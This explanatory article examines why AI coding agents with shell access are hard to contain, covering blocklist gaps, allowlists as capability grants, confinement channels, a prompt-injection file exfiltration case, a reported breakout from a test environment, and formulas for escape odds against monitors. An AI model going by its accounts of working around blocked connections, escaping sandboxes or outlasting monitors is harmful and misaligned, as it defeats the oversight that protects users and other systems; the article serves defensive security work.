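# AI agents with shell access compared with remote intruders: why they are hard to contain

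## What the comparison claims and where it comes from

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. Many agents, including nearly all that write and repair programs, have shell access, which means they can run arbitrary commands on a computer with a user's permissions. A person controlling a computer remotely works in much the same way, by typing commands and reading the output. Because of this similarity, security engineers, AI companies and academic researchers argue that anyone who gives an agent a shell should plan for it as they would for a capable remote intruder who works continuously. This argument, the remote-operator comparison, makes no claim about an agent's motives and applies even to agents that have never done harm.

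### A coding agent at work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program's tests fail. The software the developer has started, called the harness, runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and queries the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request for some action. If the model returns a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the model keeps no memory between queries, so the harness replays the conversation every time.

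In this session the model first requests the command that runs the tests, which returns an error because a software library is missing. The model requests an installation from a public registry, but the connection is blocked. It then requests a search of the disk, finds an older copy of the library in another project's folder and copies it across. The tests now run, and one fails because of a fault in the code. The model edits the faulty line, reruns the tests and reports the repair to the developer in a sentence.

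Most developers would be pleased with that, even though this developer never mentioned the other project's folder and the agent could read it only because the developer's account could. The connection may have been refused because of a fault or because a rule blocked it. The error message can look the same in either case, and the agent worked around the refusal.

Most tools do one thing, such as returning the weather, but a shell gives an agent access to every program on the machine. This is why Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, warns that an agent gone wrong can do whatever its user could do by typing a command. The agent can often reach other systems too, because developers commonly store credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right to use a system) where their programs can find them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that any shell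 command can read the credentials held in an agent's environment, and that the agent needs no software flaw to misuse them.

A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what a program can read, change and reach. Egress is the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, and an allowlist names the only destinations or actions the sandbox permits. In its documentation for the *Local shell* tool, OpenAI tells developers always to sandbox execution or to filter commands through strict lists. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, describes a "south" boundary that protects the host machine from the agent and a "north" boundary, towards the network, that keeps the data inside from leaking out and protects other people's computers from the agent.

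Such decisions are part of a threat model, which describes what someone wants to protect, from whom, what means that party has, and which barriers are used against it. A conventional threat model for a developer's laptop includes thieves and people who write malware. The remote-operator comparison adds the developer's own agent.

### The argument in four premises

Stated as an argument, the comparison runs as follows.

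1. An agent with a shell has an intruder's means of action.
2. It has, or will have, an intruder's skill.
3. It does not tire.
4. Nobody can guarantee its good conduct.

Therefore its owners should design the barriers around it as if it were hostile.

The claim that agents and intruders have the same means is the easiest to accept. An intruder who controls a machine can send text commands to a shell, with the rights of whichever account they have taken over. An agent can do the same, but it was given this access. It starts with more access than most intruders because it already has a valid account. Some writers therefore prefer to compare it to a disloyal employee, as RUSI, a British defence think tank, does in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*.

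The qualification "or will have" applies to skill because barriers tend to outlast the models they were built to contain. A team that builds a sandbox for this year's model will probably run next year's model in it, and nobody may check the sandbox in between. An owner's judgment that the current agent is too clumsy to break out doesn't cover later agents.

An agent is tireless in the sense that it doesn't get bored or need to sleep or attend to something else. But the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and each query costs money. Harnesses ease the limit on text. According to Bolin, Codex automatically replaces a long conversation with a shorter representation of it and continues. A human intruder who has failed forty times may well move to an easier target, whereas an agent stops when the model produces a final answer or the harness cuts it off. The agent's owner controls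 that cutoff, so the budget for a run is a security setting, though few people treat it as one.

The premise about conduct is only that agents are not guaranteed to behave well. It can hold even if they rarely misbehave and have no bad intentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that its models have become better aligned on most behaviour as they have improved, but it still lists harmful actions that no one asked for among the risks it designs against.

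In an ordinary threat model, the adversary has both means and intent. This comparison substitutes the lack of a guarantee about the agent's behavior for intent, and much of the resistance to it comes from that substitution. A bank makes the same substitution when it requires two signatures for a large transfer without suspecting either clerk. The bank can do this because a second signature takes little effort. The argument therefore depends on a fifth premise that its advocates seldom state: the burden of the barriers must be smaller than the damage they would prevent.

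Practice lags well behind the theory on that point. Prasakis starts from the contradiction that coding agents are untrusted but need autonomy on their users' machines. He surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and the results suggested that fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. He recruited partly through his own contacts and treats the result as anecdotal. Willison, writing as a practitioner, gives the same impression. He writes that agents that ask for approval of nearly every command are tedious and less effective, and that most people who switch the approvals off simply take the risk.

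### Why the claim covers agents as a class

The comparison covers any agent with a shell, whatever the cause of a bad action. For example, an agent might run a command that deletes a folder of customer records because it misread the task and took the folder for temporary files. It might run the same command because of prompt injection, where an outsider places text in a document or web page and the agent follows it as an instruction. The cause might also be reward hacking, where the agent gets a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as by removing the records that a test was meant to check. Or the agent might be pursuing a goal of its own. The operating system receives the same command in all four cases, so a barrier that stops it in one case stops it in the others.

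Recent threat models adopt this view openly. *SideKernel* treats the agent itself as the adversary, with full privileges inside the sandbox, and Prasakis calls the reason it turns hostile "immaterial". *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving agents' commands, assumes a harmless request and an agent that may make mistakes, exceed what the user intended or follow untrusted content in a project's files. Anthropic also considers careless or malicious users. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of its sandboxes, where it observes that nobody can steal credentials that never enter the sandbox, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker.

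This breadth is the comparison's most useful feature. A reader who finds the idea of machines with their own goals fanciful must still accept the conclusion, because prompt injection alone is enough to support it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, planted instructions in configuration files that two popular coding assistants read. Across 314 test cases, attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The products and models dated from 2025, so these figures are poor guides to present rates, but the way the assistants failed is less dated. One assistant, given a one-line planted instruction to look for credentials, began with a slow search of the whole disk and then worked out how to narrow it without further instruction.

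Treating agents as a class, however, leaves out why an agent does something harmful. Fixed limits on files, networks and credentials work the same way whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to estimate how often agents will test those limits, or to make this rarer by training the model or screening what it reads. An agent that has misread its task is also not trying to hide. The argument therefore supports fixed limits much better than it supports any particular way of detecting harmful actions as they happen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarises a similar position from Anthropic, that safety depends on such limits and cannot rest on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards alone.

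### From AI hackers to agent collectives

Much of the argument was in print before agents with shell access were common. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) predicted that AI systems would find and exploit loopholes at a speed, scale and scope that human institutions could not match, because the systems would not share people's limits. He made the case at greater length in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center. He used "hacking" to cover exploiting tax codes, financial markets and legislation as well as breaking into computers, and he said he was not assuming evil intent. The mechanism he described was reward hacking, and his examples were modest: a simulated footballer that kicked the ball out of play to draw the goalkeeper away from the goal, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive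 backwards because it had no bump sensors on its back.

Schneier thought ambiguity would hold such systems back for a time, because an AI needs formal rules, a stated goal and feedback, and most of life offers none of these. Developers later connected their agents to shells, where ambiguity is a weak defence because a shell offers a good deal of all three. Commands have exact syntax, and a failed one usually returns an error that helps with the next attempt.

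Writers concerned with catastrophic risk from AI reached the comparison from another side. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, the product of a 2023 research fellowship, took state-linked hacking groups as its model for a hostile AI. Such groups, which the security trade calls advanced persistent threats, may put tens or hundreds of people to work on one target for months or years. The post set a lower bound of 10,000 hours of skilled labour for an attack on a high-value target and asked how long an AI system would need to do the same work. Its reasoning amounts to a short formula:

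T = W / (N × V × F)

Here W is the workload in human hours, N the number of agents, V their speed relative to a person, and F the share of their actions they can devote to the attack without their overseers noticing. A hundred agents working at five times human speed, and able to devote one action in a hundred to the attack, would need 2,000 hours, or nearly twelve weeks. Ten agents watched more closely during a training run, and able to devote only one action in a thousand, would need about 23 years.

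The workload estimate rests partly on intuition, and the formula assumes that work can be divided neatly among agents with human-like abilities, which did not exist in 2023. The formula did turn stamina and oversight into quantities that readers could dispute. It also led the post to expect the danger late in deployment, after supervision had loosened. In the best-known case so far, however, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They were pursuing the tasks they had been set and did not need to limit themselves to one action in a hundred.

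By 2024 the idea had reached mainstream policy writing. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab, described hacking as a likely stepping-stone for an intelligent system to escape the limits its creator had imposed. Ryan Hurst applied the comparison to everyday engineering in *The Rise of the Accidental Insider and the AI Attacker*, a 2025 post on the blog Unmitigated Risk. He likened a benign agent to a well-meaning, occasionally confused employee with unlimited rights on the system, and argued that both this agent and the models that attackers deploy on purpose call for a threat model of "machine speed, machine patience". He therefore advised assuming that the agent will try to use every permission it has, capping its running time, and regularly restoring its environment to a known state so that it gains nothing from patience. His point about patience does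 not depend on his claim about speed, which is overstated. He writes that an exploit that takes a person hours could take an agent milliseconds, but an agent has to query a model before each new step, and only a script that it has already written runs that fast.

OpenAI adopted the idea in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The company wrote that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction or are constrained by the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers. Earlier writers had used human attackers as a model for what AI might do, whereas OpenAI used its own agents as a model for what human attackers would soon deploy. It also added that agents can share discoveries and build on one another's progress, a point the four premises leave out.

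OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and a "critical shift in the security landscape" is a more comfortable explanation than a missed alarm, though the report concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Outside specialists saw less of a shift. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a security training institute, argues that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating code and watching credentials. It describes the moves as familiar and the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", as new. This is close to the plainest form of the remote-operator comparison.

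### Which evidence bears on which premise

The four premises need different kinds of support, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as if it settled another.

Anyone can learn almost everything about what an agent has the means to do by reading its harness's documentation and seeing which account the harness uses and what that account can reach. How far an owner can restrict a shell before it stops being useful is an open theoretical question.

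Evaluators measure agents' skill by placing them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attack or defence, and recording how far they get. These tests often turn safeguards off and explicitly tell the agent to break in, so they measure what the agent can do but not what it would do unasked. Investigations of real intrusions in which people used agents also provide evidence of skill, but investigators have to work out how much the human contributed.

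Stamina matters partly because, if each attempt has a small chance of success, at least one of many attempts will probably succeed, unless they all fail for the same reason. Experiments that give the same agent more time or more text to work with can show whether further attempts help or keep failing for the same reason.

Conduct is the hardest to study. Researchers put a barrier in an agent's way, give no instructions about crossing it, and count how often the agent crosses. The results can mislead if the setting is unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in 2026, warns that cybersecurity evaluations create selection pressure towards persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. An incident that begins in such a test, as the July 2026 intrusion did, proves that a behaviour is possible but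 gives almost no idea of how often it occurs in ordinary work, such as tidying up a spreadsheet. Estimating that frequency requires records from deployed agents, including sessions in which nothing went wrong, and those records cover only the tasks that customers set.

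## Theory: why a shell is hard to fence in

If an agent has only a fixed set of tools, its owner can list everything it is able to do, but nobody can make such a list for an agent with a shell. A shell can pass the output of one program to the next, so a few hundred small utilities give a practically unlimited number of combinations. It also lets an agent write and run a new program, or install one that a stranger wrote. Withholding the shell doesn't always prevent this, because an agent with one tool for editing code and another for running the tests can put any program into the tests and run it.

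### Many commands for one effect

Owners often respond with a list of forbidden commands. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, explain formally why such lists have gaps. A rule in the list is a test on the text of a command, which either matches or doesn't. An operation, such as deleting a particular file, is a change in the state of the machine:

s′ = o(s)

Here s is the state before the command runs, s′ is the state afterwards, and o is the operation. The rule checks the command's text, but o causes the damage, and many different texts produce the same o.

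Chen and Lin tested 1,709 lists of blocked commands that developers had published on GitHub. They found that 69.0–98.6% of the lists left open another way to perform an operation they blocked, and calculated that closing the routes to specific operations would take 217 more commands on average. The tests covered file operations but not network access. Some gaps existed because developers didn't know about obscure commands, and a longer list would close those. Developers left other gaps deliberately because the agent needed a versatile command for ordinary work, and more diligence would not close them.

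A filter that blocked commands based on their effects would do better, but a perfect one is impossible. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether running it will have a given effect. A filter can refuse every program whose effects it cannot determine, but it then works as a list of permissions, with everything else forbidden.

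### Principles from 1975

Security engineers have recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder included this among eight design principles for protection mechanisms in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and traced the idea to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which users soon report, while a mistake in a list of exclusions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Agent products do not always follow this advice. According to *Sandboxing*, Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, if the sandbox cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though owners can change that setting.

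Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents that mean no harm. A shell running under a developer's account violates it from the start, because fixing a test, for example, requires very little of the account's access.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run during start-up, before the user had consented to anything. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Remote tools raise the same problem, because their operators can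 change them after a user has approved them. Some checks cover only part of what an agent does. GitHub warns that the firewall for its coding agent applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool, which leaves out some tool servers and set-up steps.

Saltzer and Schroeder were less sure about the work factor, a principle from physical security that compares the effort needed to defeat a barrier with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough to stop someone who must type each guess at a terminal but is almost useless against a computer that tries a million a second. An agent with a shell can write a script that makes guesses at computer speed. For many barriers, however, the work factor can't be calculated this way, because defeating them depends on finding a flaw, and how long that will take is very hard to estimate.

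### The confinement problem

These principles mostly govern what a program may access. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked what a program might do with data it is allowed to read. A customer gives data to a service, a program belonging to someone else, and wants an answer without the service passing the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. If the service gives a wrong answer, the customer at least has the answer as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

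Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service writes something that another program reads later. Legitimate channels are outputs the service must produce anyway, such as the bill, whose amounts can encode data and which the service's owner must receive. Covert channels are features of the machine not designed for communication, such as the load one program puts on the system, which another can observe. A covert channel may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the effect on the system isn't zero.

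A program that keeps no memory between calls is certain to be confined if it cannot call any other program. Lampson dismissed this total isolation as impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed a rule of transitivity instead, under which the system must also confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the customer determine everything the confined program sends through them. This works even for the bill, which the customer can compute from published prices. Enforcing this rule on covert channels may take substantial resources, and he suggested that some customers might settle for a limit on how much could leak. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to Purdue University lecture slides summarising his paper, a system can close storage and legitimate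 channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels seems to slow it down unreasonably.

Coding agents fit this scheme with some differences. Lampson worried about the owner of the service, while a developer who runs an agent has to consider anyone who might attempt prompt injection. Lampson also assumed that a confined program could easily do without memory, but agents keep notes, project files and saved instructions between sessions, and Anthropic expects attackers to plant text there that takes effect each time the agent starts. Covert channels matter less in practice, because most agents have other ways to send out much more data. A bill can be computed in advance, but an agent's code cannot, because a developer who could specify the code exactly would not need the agent.

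### The openings that work requires

An agent in total isolation can't do much programming. Modern software depends on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries. The agent also has to fetch source code and send its changes to a repository. Unless the model runs on the same machine, the harness must also send it the conversation. Anthropic notes that even with isolation, the files Claude reads still go to the model's provider.

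People also need logs and messages to find out what the agent did. Other agents may read these, so they can be a risk even when they go only to the owner's own staff. When Anthropic employees shared a malicious prompt on the company's internal chat to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

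Owners usually control these openings by destination. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for Codex cloud tasks, says that the agent has no internet access by default. Developers who switch it on can choose a ready-made allowlist of about 70 domains for common dependencies. The list includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, each of which covers many services. OpenAI applies a similar policy to its own use of Codex, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. Docker's *Policies*, the documentation for another sandbox, warns that permission to reach github.com covers any content there, including whatever its users have posted.

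An outsider's report about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, showed the company how much a single allowlist entry can permit. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot work without them. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload the user's other files to those servers, into the attacker's account. The proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, let the files through because the address was permitted. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now prefers to think of each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function available at that address. To fix the problem, Anthropic kept the address on the allowlist but changed the proxy to pass only requests that carry the session's own credential.

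A careful owner will write the allowlist in terms of functions, which is harder than listing addresses. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a Linux sandbox, Wang and Zheng (2026) argue that useful rules often have to specify the type of request and the exact path on a server. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can read those details only if the owner sets up the sandbox to let the proxy decrypt the traffic.

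### Indirect paths

Even a complete list of functions leaves out the effects those functions can cause indirectly. In their 2003 conference paper *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it can do to objects it accesses directly, while its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission. Similarly, an agent that cannot connect to a machine may be able to reach it through a service that can, without breaking any rule or exploiting any flaw.

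Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. An owner who has minimised an agent's permissions may have done little to limit its authority.

They also describe a way to find an upper limit on an agent's authority. Every program, service and store of data is drawn as a point, with an arrow wherever one of them may act on another. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent to an object, the agent has no authority over it. If a chain exists, the agent may have authority over the object, depending on how the programs along the way behave. This method overstates the danger, since most of those programs will not aid an attack. But when it finds no chain, that result is reliable as long as the drawing is complete and the barriers work as designed.

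### What one modest agent can reach

For example, a coding agent might run in a sandbox on a developer's machine. Its owner lets it install packages from a public registry and push changes to one repository, and believes that these are its only openings. The table lists the outward arrows, including those for the logs and the connection to the model, which the owner overlooked.

| Opening | What the agent reaches directly | What it may reach through others |
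|---|---|---|
| Files in the sandbox | The project, and any other file or credential that the sandbox exposes | Programs outside the sandbox that later open or run files the agent has changed |
| Connection to the model | The provider's servers, which receive what the agent reads | Other functions at the same address, such as file storage |
| Package registry | Every package that anyone has published there, including code that runs during installation | Other developers, if the agent finds a credential for publishing packages; the wider internet, if a company's own package service fetches files on request |
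| Repository | The project's code and history, and the host's other functions if the rule names only the host | Everyone who reads the repository; build servers; colleagues' computers; other agents; live systems, if the team releases changes automatically |
| Logs | The record of the session | The people and agents who read that record |

Few of the entries in the last column appear in the agent's settings, and other teams may be responsible for them. The build servers are probably the most important. Many teams have a server that builds and tests each change automatically, so when the agent pushes a change, a machine outside the sandbox runs whatever the agent wrote. That machine often has its own internet access and holds credentials for releasing software. A company's own package service needs similar care. It removes the agent's direct connection to the public registry, but the agent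 can still reach the service, which is connected to the internet. Flaws in such a service gave OpenAI's models unintended internet access in July 2026, according to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026).

An owner can remove much of this. In OpenAI's cloud tasks, a set-up phase downloads the packages, the system removes any secrets the set-up needed, and the agent then works offline by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that attaches the real credential and checks that the agent pushes only to its assigned branch. The team can also hold back automatic builds until a person has read the change. The code itself remains a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and someone will eventually run it because that is why it was written.

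### What operating systems can already do

Many engineers will reply that operating systems have confined untrusted programs for decades. Lampson wrote in 1973 that people knew well enough how to let one program run another safely, and treated leaks as the unsolved part. The usual method is to restrict effects, whatever command produces them. According to Anthropic, every process started by Claude Code's shell commands inherits the sandbox's limits. An operating system that stops the agent from writing outside a folder also stops any program the agent creates from doing so, which makes the endless variety of commands matter much less.

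Anthropic's experience supports this reply. The company reports that the standard isolation software in its products held up, while the components Anthropic added failed, including the proxy that let the files through. It concludes that agents may be a new category of software but still read files, open connections and start processes like any other program.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. They examined four open-source personal assistants and found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, but that established techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses. They left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, so the failures may be less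 common there. They also judge some agent capabilities to be insecure by design, and say a sandbox is effective only if it mediates all the relevant effects.

The older methods work best when an administrator knows what a program needs. A web server does much the same thing every day, so the administrator can list the files and connections it uses and refuse the rest. An agent decides what to run as it goes. Wang and Zheng describe a task that installs packages and then runs tests. The installation needs network access and the tests should not have it, but a single fixed policy has to cover both. Their sandbox lets the harness tighten the rules during the task while the kernel keeps enforcing the fixed limits. This helps if the harness can recognise when one phase ends and another begins, so part of the protection depends on interpreting what the agent is doing.

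Agents also mix data with instructions. An operating system gives each program its own memory, and programs exchange data through explicit channels, but a model receives the user's request, the harness's rules and text from a stranger's web page in a single context. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants combined trusted and untrusted data in this way, and saw no deliberate attempt to isolate one tool's output from the next tool's work.

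Wang and Zheng attribute the danger to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Isolating the whole agent more strictly does not solve this because, as they observe, a legitimate step often needs all three. They suggest splitting tasks into stages, so that the stage exposed to untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content. Some everyday work is hard to split this way. For example, to fix a bug that a stranger has reported, a coding agent has to read the report, read the private code and push a change.

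## Theory: the arithmetic of repeated attempts

A sandbox in which an agent can do useful work always has some openings, and the agent can try them more than once. The agent never tires, but this matters only if extra attempts raise its chance of escaping. We can estimate the increase with elementary probability.

### At least one success

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of getting past a barrier each time it tries, and no try affects another. It fails one try with probability 1 − p and fails all of n tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

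P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure attacks on models, gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%, even though the attempts don't improve.

If each of n independent tries has a small probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is close to n × p while n is much smaller than 1/p, so ten times as many tries give nearly ten times the chance. At n = 1/p, the chance is about 63%. Suppose p is one in 10,000. A person who tries once every five minutes for an eight-hour day has about a 1% chance of succeeding. An agent that tries once every ten seconds, day and night, has about a 58% chance by the end of the first day.

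The formula also applies to many agents doing ordinary work. In its 2026 system card (a report on pre-release testing) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says it saw the model try to get around a restriction on web access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a company whose agents produced 10,000 responses would have a 63% chance of at least one such attempt. Real attempts probably cluster in tasks that run into a restriction, so some companies would see several and many would see none.

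### When tries are not independent

We can check the formula against Anthropic's figures for prompt injection. These cover attacks by outsiders on a model, not attempts by an agent to leave a sandbox, so they are relevant here only for showing how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts. With p = 0.001, the formula predicts 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, after 100 attempts.

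The gap may not be evidence against independence, because the inputs are rounded and the sample was small. A true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15% would round to 0.1%, so the prediction could be anywhere from 4.9% to 13.9%. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, the test had 19 scenarios, so a single scenario in which attempts always succeeded would add more than five percentage points.

According to the system card, the security company Gray Swan chose the attacks used in the 100 attempts from an existing pool because they had worked on several models. Anthropic's description of these attempts as "adaptive" also needs correcting, because it suggests an attacker who learns from each failure. For attacks refined against the model itself, Anthropic used a different Gray Swan tool and allowed it 200 attempts at each scenario. The table compares those results with the ones above and with an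 older model's figures, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, attacks from a pool | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
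| Opus 4.7, refined attacks, coding | 2.34% | 200 | 99% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7, refined attacks, computer use | 0.46% | 200 | 60% | 7.14% |

The formula's prediction is close for ten attempts but far too high for 200. The main reason seems to be that some scenarios are much harder than others. The computer-use test had 14 cases, so 7.14% corresponds to one case. The single-attempt rate of 0.46% corresponds to 13 successes in 2,800 attempts. The attacker therefore succeeded about 13 times in one case and never in the rest, so the average doesn't match the success rate for any single case.

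A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Anthropic reports that 9.26% of attempts succeeded across 40 coding scenarios without its detectors for injected text. Yet nine scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If each attempt had a 9.26% chance of succeeding in every scenario, the chance of any given scenario surviving would have been about four in a billion. The average success rate is also a poor guide to how many scenarios are eventually broken. Only 2.68% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, but they broke 27 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 31 for Fable 5.1.

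Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used records of language models repeatedly attempting 128 mathematics problems, and of attackers repeatedly trying to make models answer 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance across all items fell much more slowly, because a few very hard items were still failing after many attempts.

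For example, suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing n times in a row is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ over that range, or 1/(n + 1). After 100 tries, about 1% of the problems remain unsolved, and halving that remainder takes roughly another 100 tries. If every problem had p = 0.5, one more try would halve it. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an exception that fits their explanation. Llama 3 8B, a small model, complied with every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no hard requests left to slow the improvement in its average.

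Uneven barriers can still be unsafe. Imagine 100 doors, of which 99 never open and one opens on 10% of tries, so the average chance per try is 0.1%. An agent that picks a door at random and tries it 100 times has about a 1% chance of getting through, because it has probably picked a door that never opens. An agent that tries each door once has a 10% chance, which is close to what the formula gives for 100 independent tries at 0.1% each. For a sandbox with many openings, the formula's estimate is therefore likely to be roughly right for an agent that varies its approach and much too high for one that does not.

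Tries can also depend on one another to the agent's advantage. An error message may reveal why a command failed, which raises p on later tries and makes the formula's result too low. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks for this reason. In Anthropic's tests, differences between scenarios seem to have mattered more than what the attacker learned.

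### What a run of failures proves

If a barrier has no flaw within the agent's reach, p is zero and no number of attempts will succeed. But an owner can't easily tell a very small p from zero, because both can produce a long run of failures. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, values of p up to about 3/n remain plausible, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, when it reasoned before acting, withstood all 200 attempts in each of the 40 coding scenarios. For any one scenario, a success rate of up to about 1.5% is still plausible.

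Repeated failures are some evidence that a barrier is sound. Suppose an owner thinks a barrier is equally likely to be sound or to have a flaw that an agent would find on 1% of tries. After 200 failures, the owner should put the chance of a flaw at about 12%. But this estimate applies only to that barrier and that agent. An update to the sandbox can introduce a flaw, and a more skilled model may find one that its predecessor could not.

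### The chance of being caught first

So far the agent has been free to go on failing. Now let d be the chance that the owner notices a given try and removes the agent before the next one. On each try the agent succeeds with probability p. It gets another try only if it failed and the owner missed it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the chances of success on the first try, the second and so on gives:

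p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − p)²(1 − d)² + … = p / (p + d − pd)

If an agent has a 0.001 chance of succeeding on each attempt (p) and a 0.01 chance of being caught (d), it succeeds before the owner removes it about 9% of the time. If d is 0.0001 instead, it succeeds about 91% of the time. When p and d are both small, the odds of success are roughly p to d, so an agent twice as likely to succeed as to be caught on each attempt eventually succeeds about two times in three.

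This formula doesn't depend on the number of tries or their speed. When d = 0.01, an agent gains almost nothing from being willing to continue indefinitely, because on average it succeeds or is detected after only about 91 tries. When d = 0.0001, the average rises to about 909 tries, and the willingness to continue becomes valuable. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card says that real attackers usually can't make the hundreds of attempts its test attacker made, because repetition raises the chance of detection. This also suggests that d is not constant, since anyone who reads the logs should be more likely to notice 300 refused connections in an hour than a single one.

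Speed matters again if the owner is slow to respond. Suppose the owner notices one try in a hundred but needs an hour to act on it. An agent that makes a try every ten seconds can make 360 more in that hour, which raises its overall chance of success from 9% to about 37%. An intruder who makes one try every five minutes can make only 12 more, which raises the chance to about 10%.

Catching an agent also has to end its session, because if the harness only blocks the action, the agent can try something else. Claude Code has a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, and Anthropic says it catches about 83% of overeager ones before they run. If the agent can continue after each block, the chance that at least one of ten such actions gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%, assuming independence. If the first block ended the session, the chance would be 17%, however many actions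 the agent would otherwise have attempted. The 84% is probably too high, since the reviewing model is likely to give similar verdicts on similar commands.

Owners have good reason not to end a session at the first block, because the reviewing model also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. A session of 200 harmless commands would have a 55% chance of being ended by mistake. A harness that stopped at the third block would cut this to about 5%, but an agent that kept trying would then have a 43% chance of getting at least one overeager action through. Allowing more blocks makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, and only a more accurate reviewer reduces both.

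### Keeping partial successes

Many owners rely on several barriers in a row. Suppose an agent has to get out of a sandbox, obtain a credential and enter a protected server, and has a one-in-ten chance at each. If any failure sends it back to the start, its chance of passing all three in one try is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and it needs 1,000 tries on average. If it keeps each success, it needs an average of ten tries for each barrier, or 30 in all. With k barriers and a chance p of passing each one, the average number of tries is 1/pᵏ when failure sends the agent back to the start and k/p when it does not.

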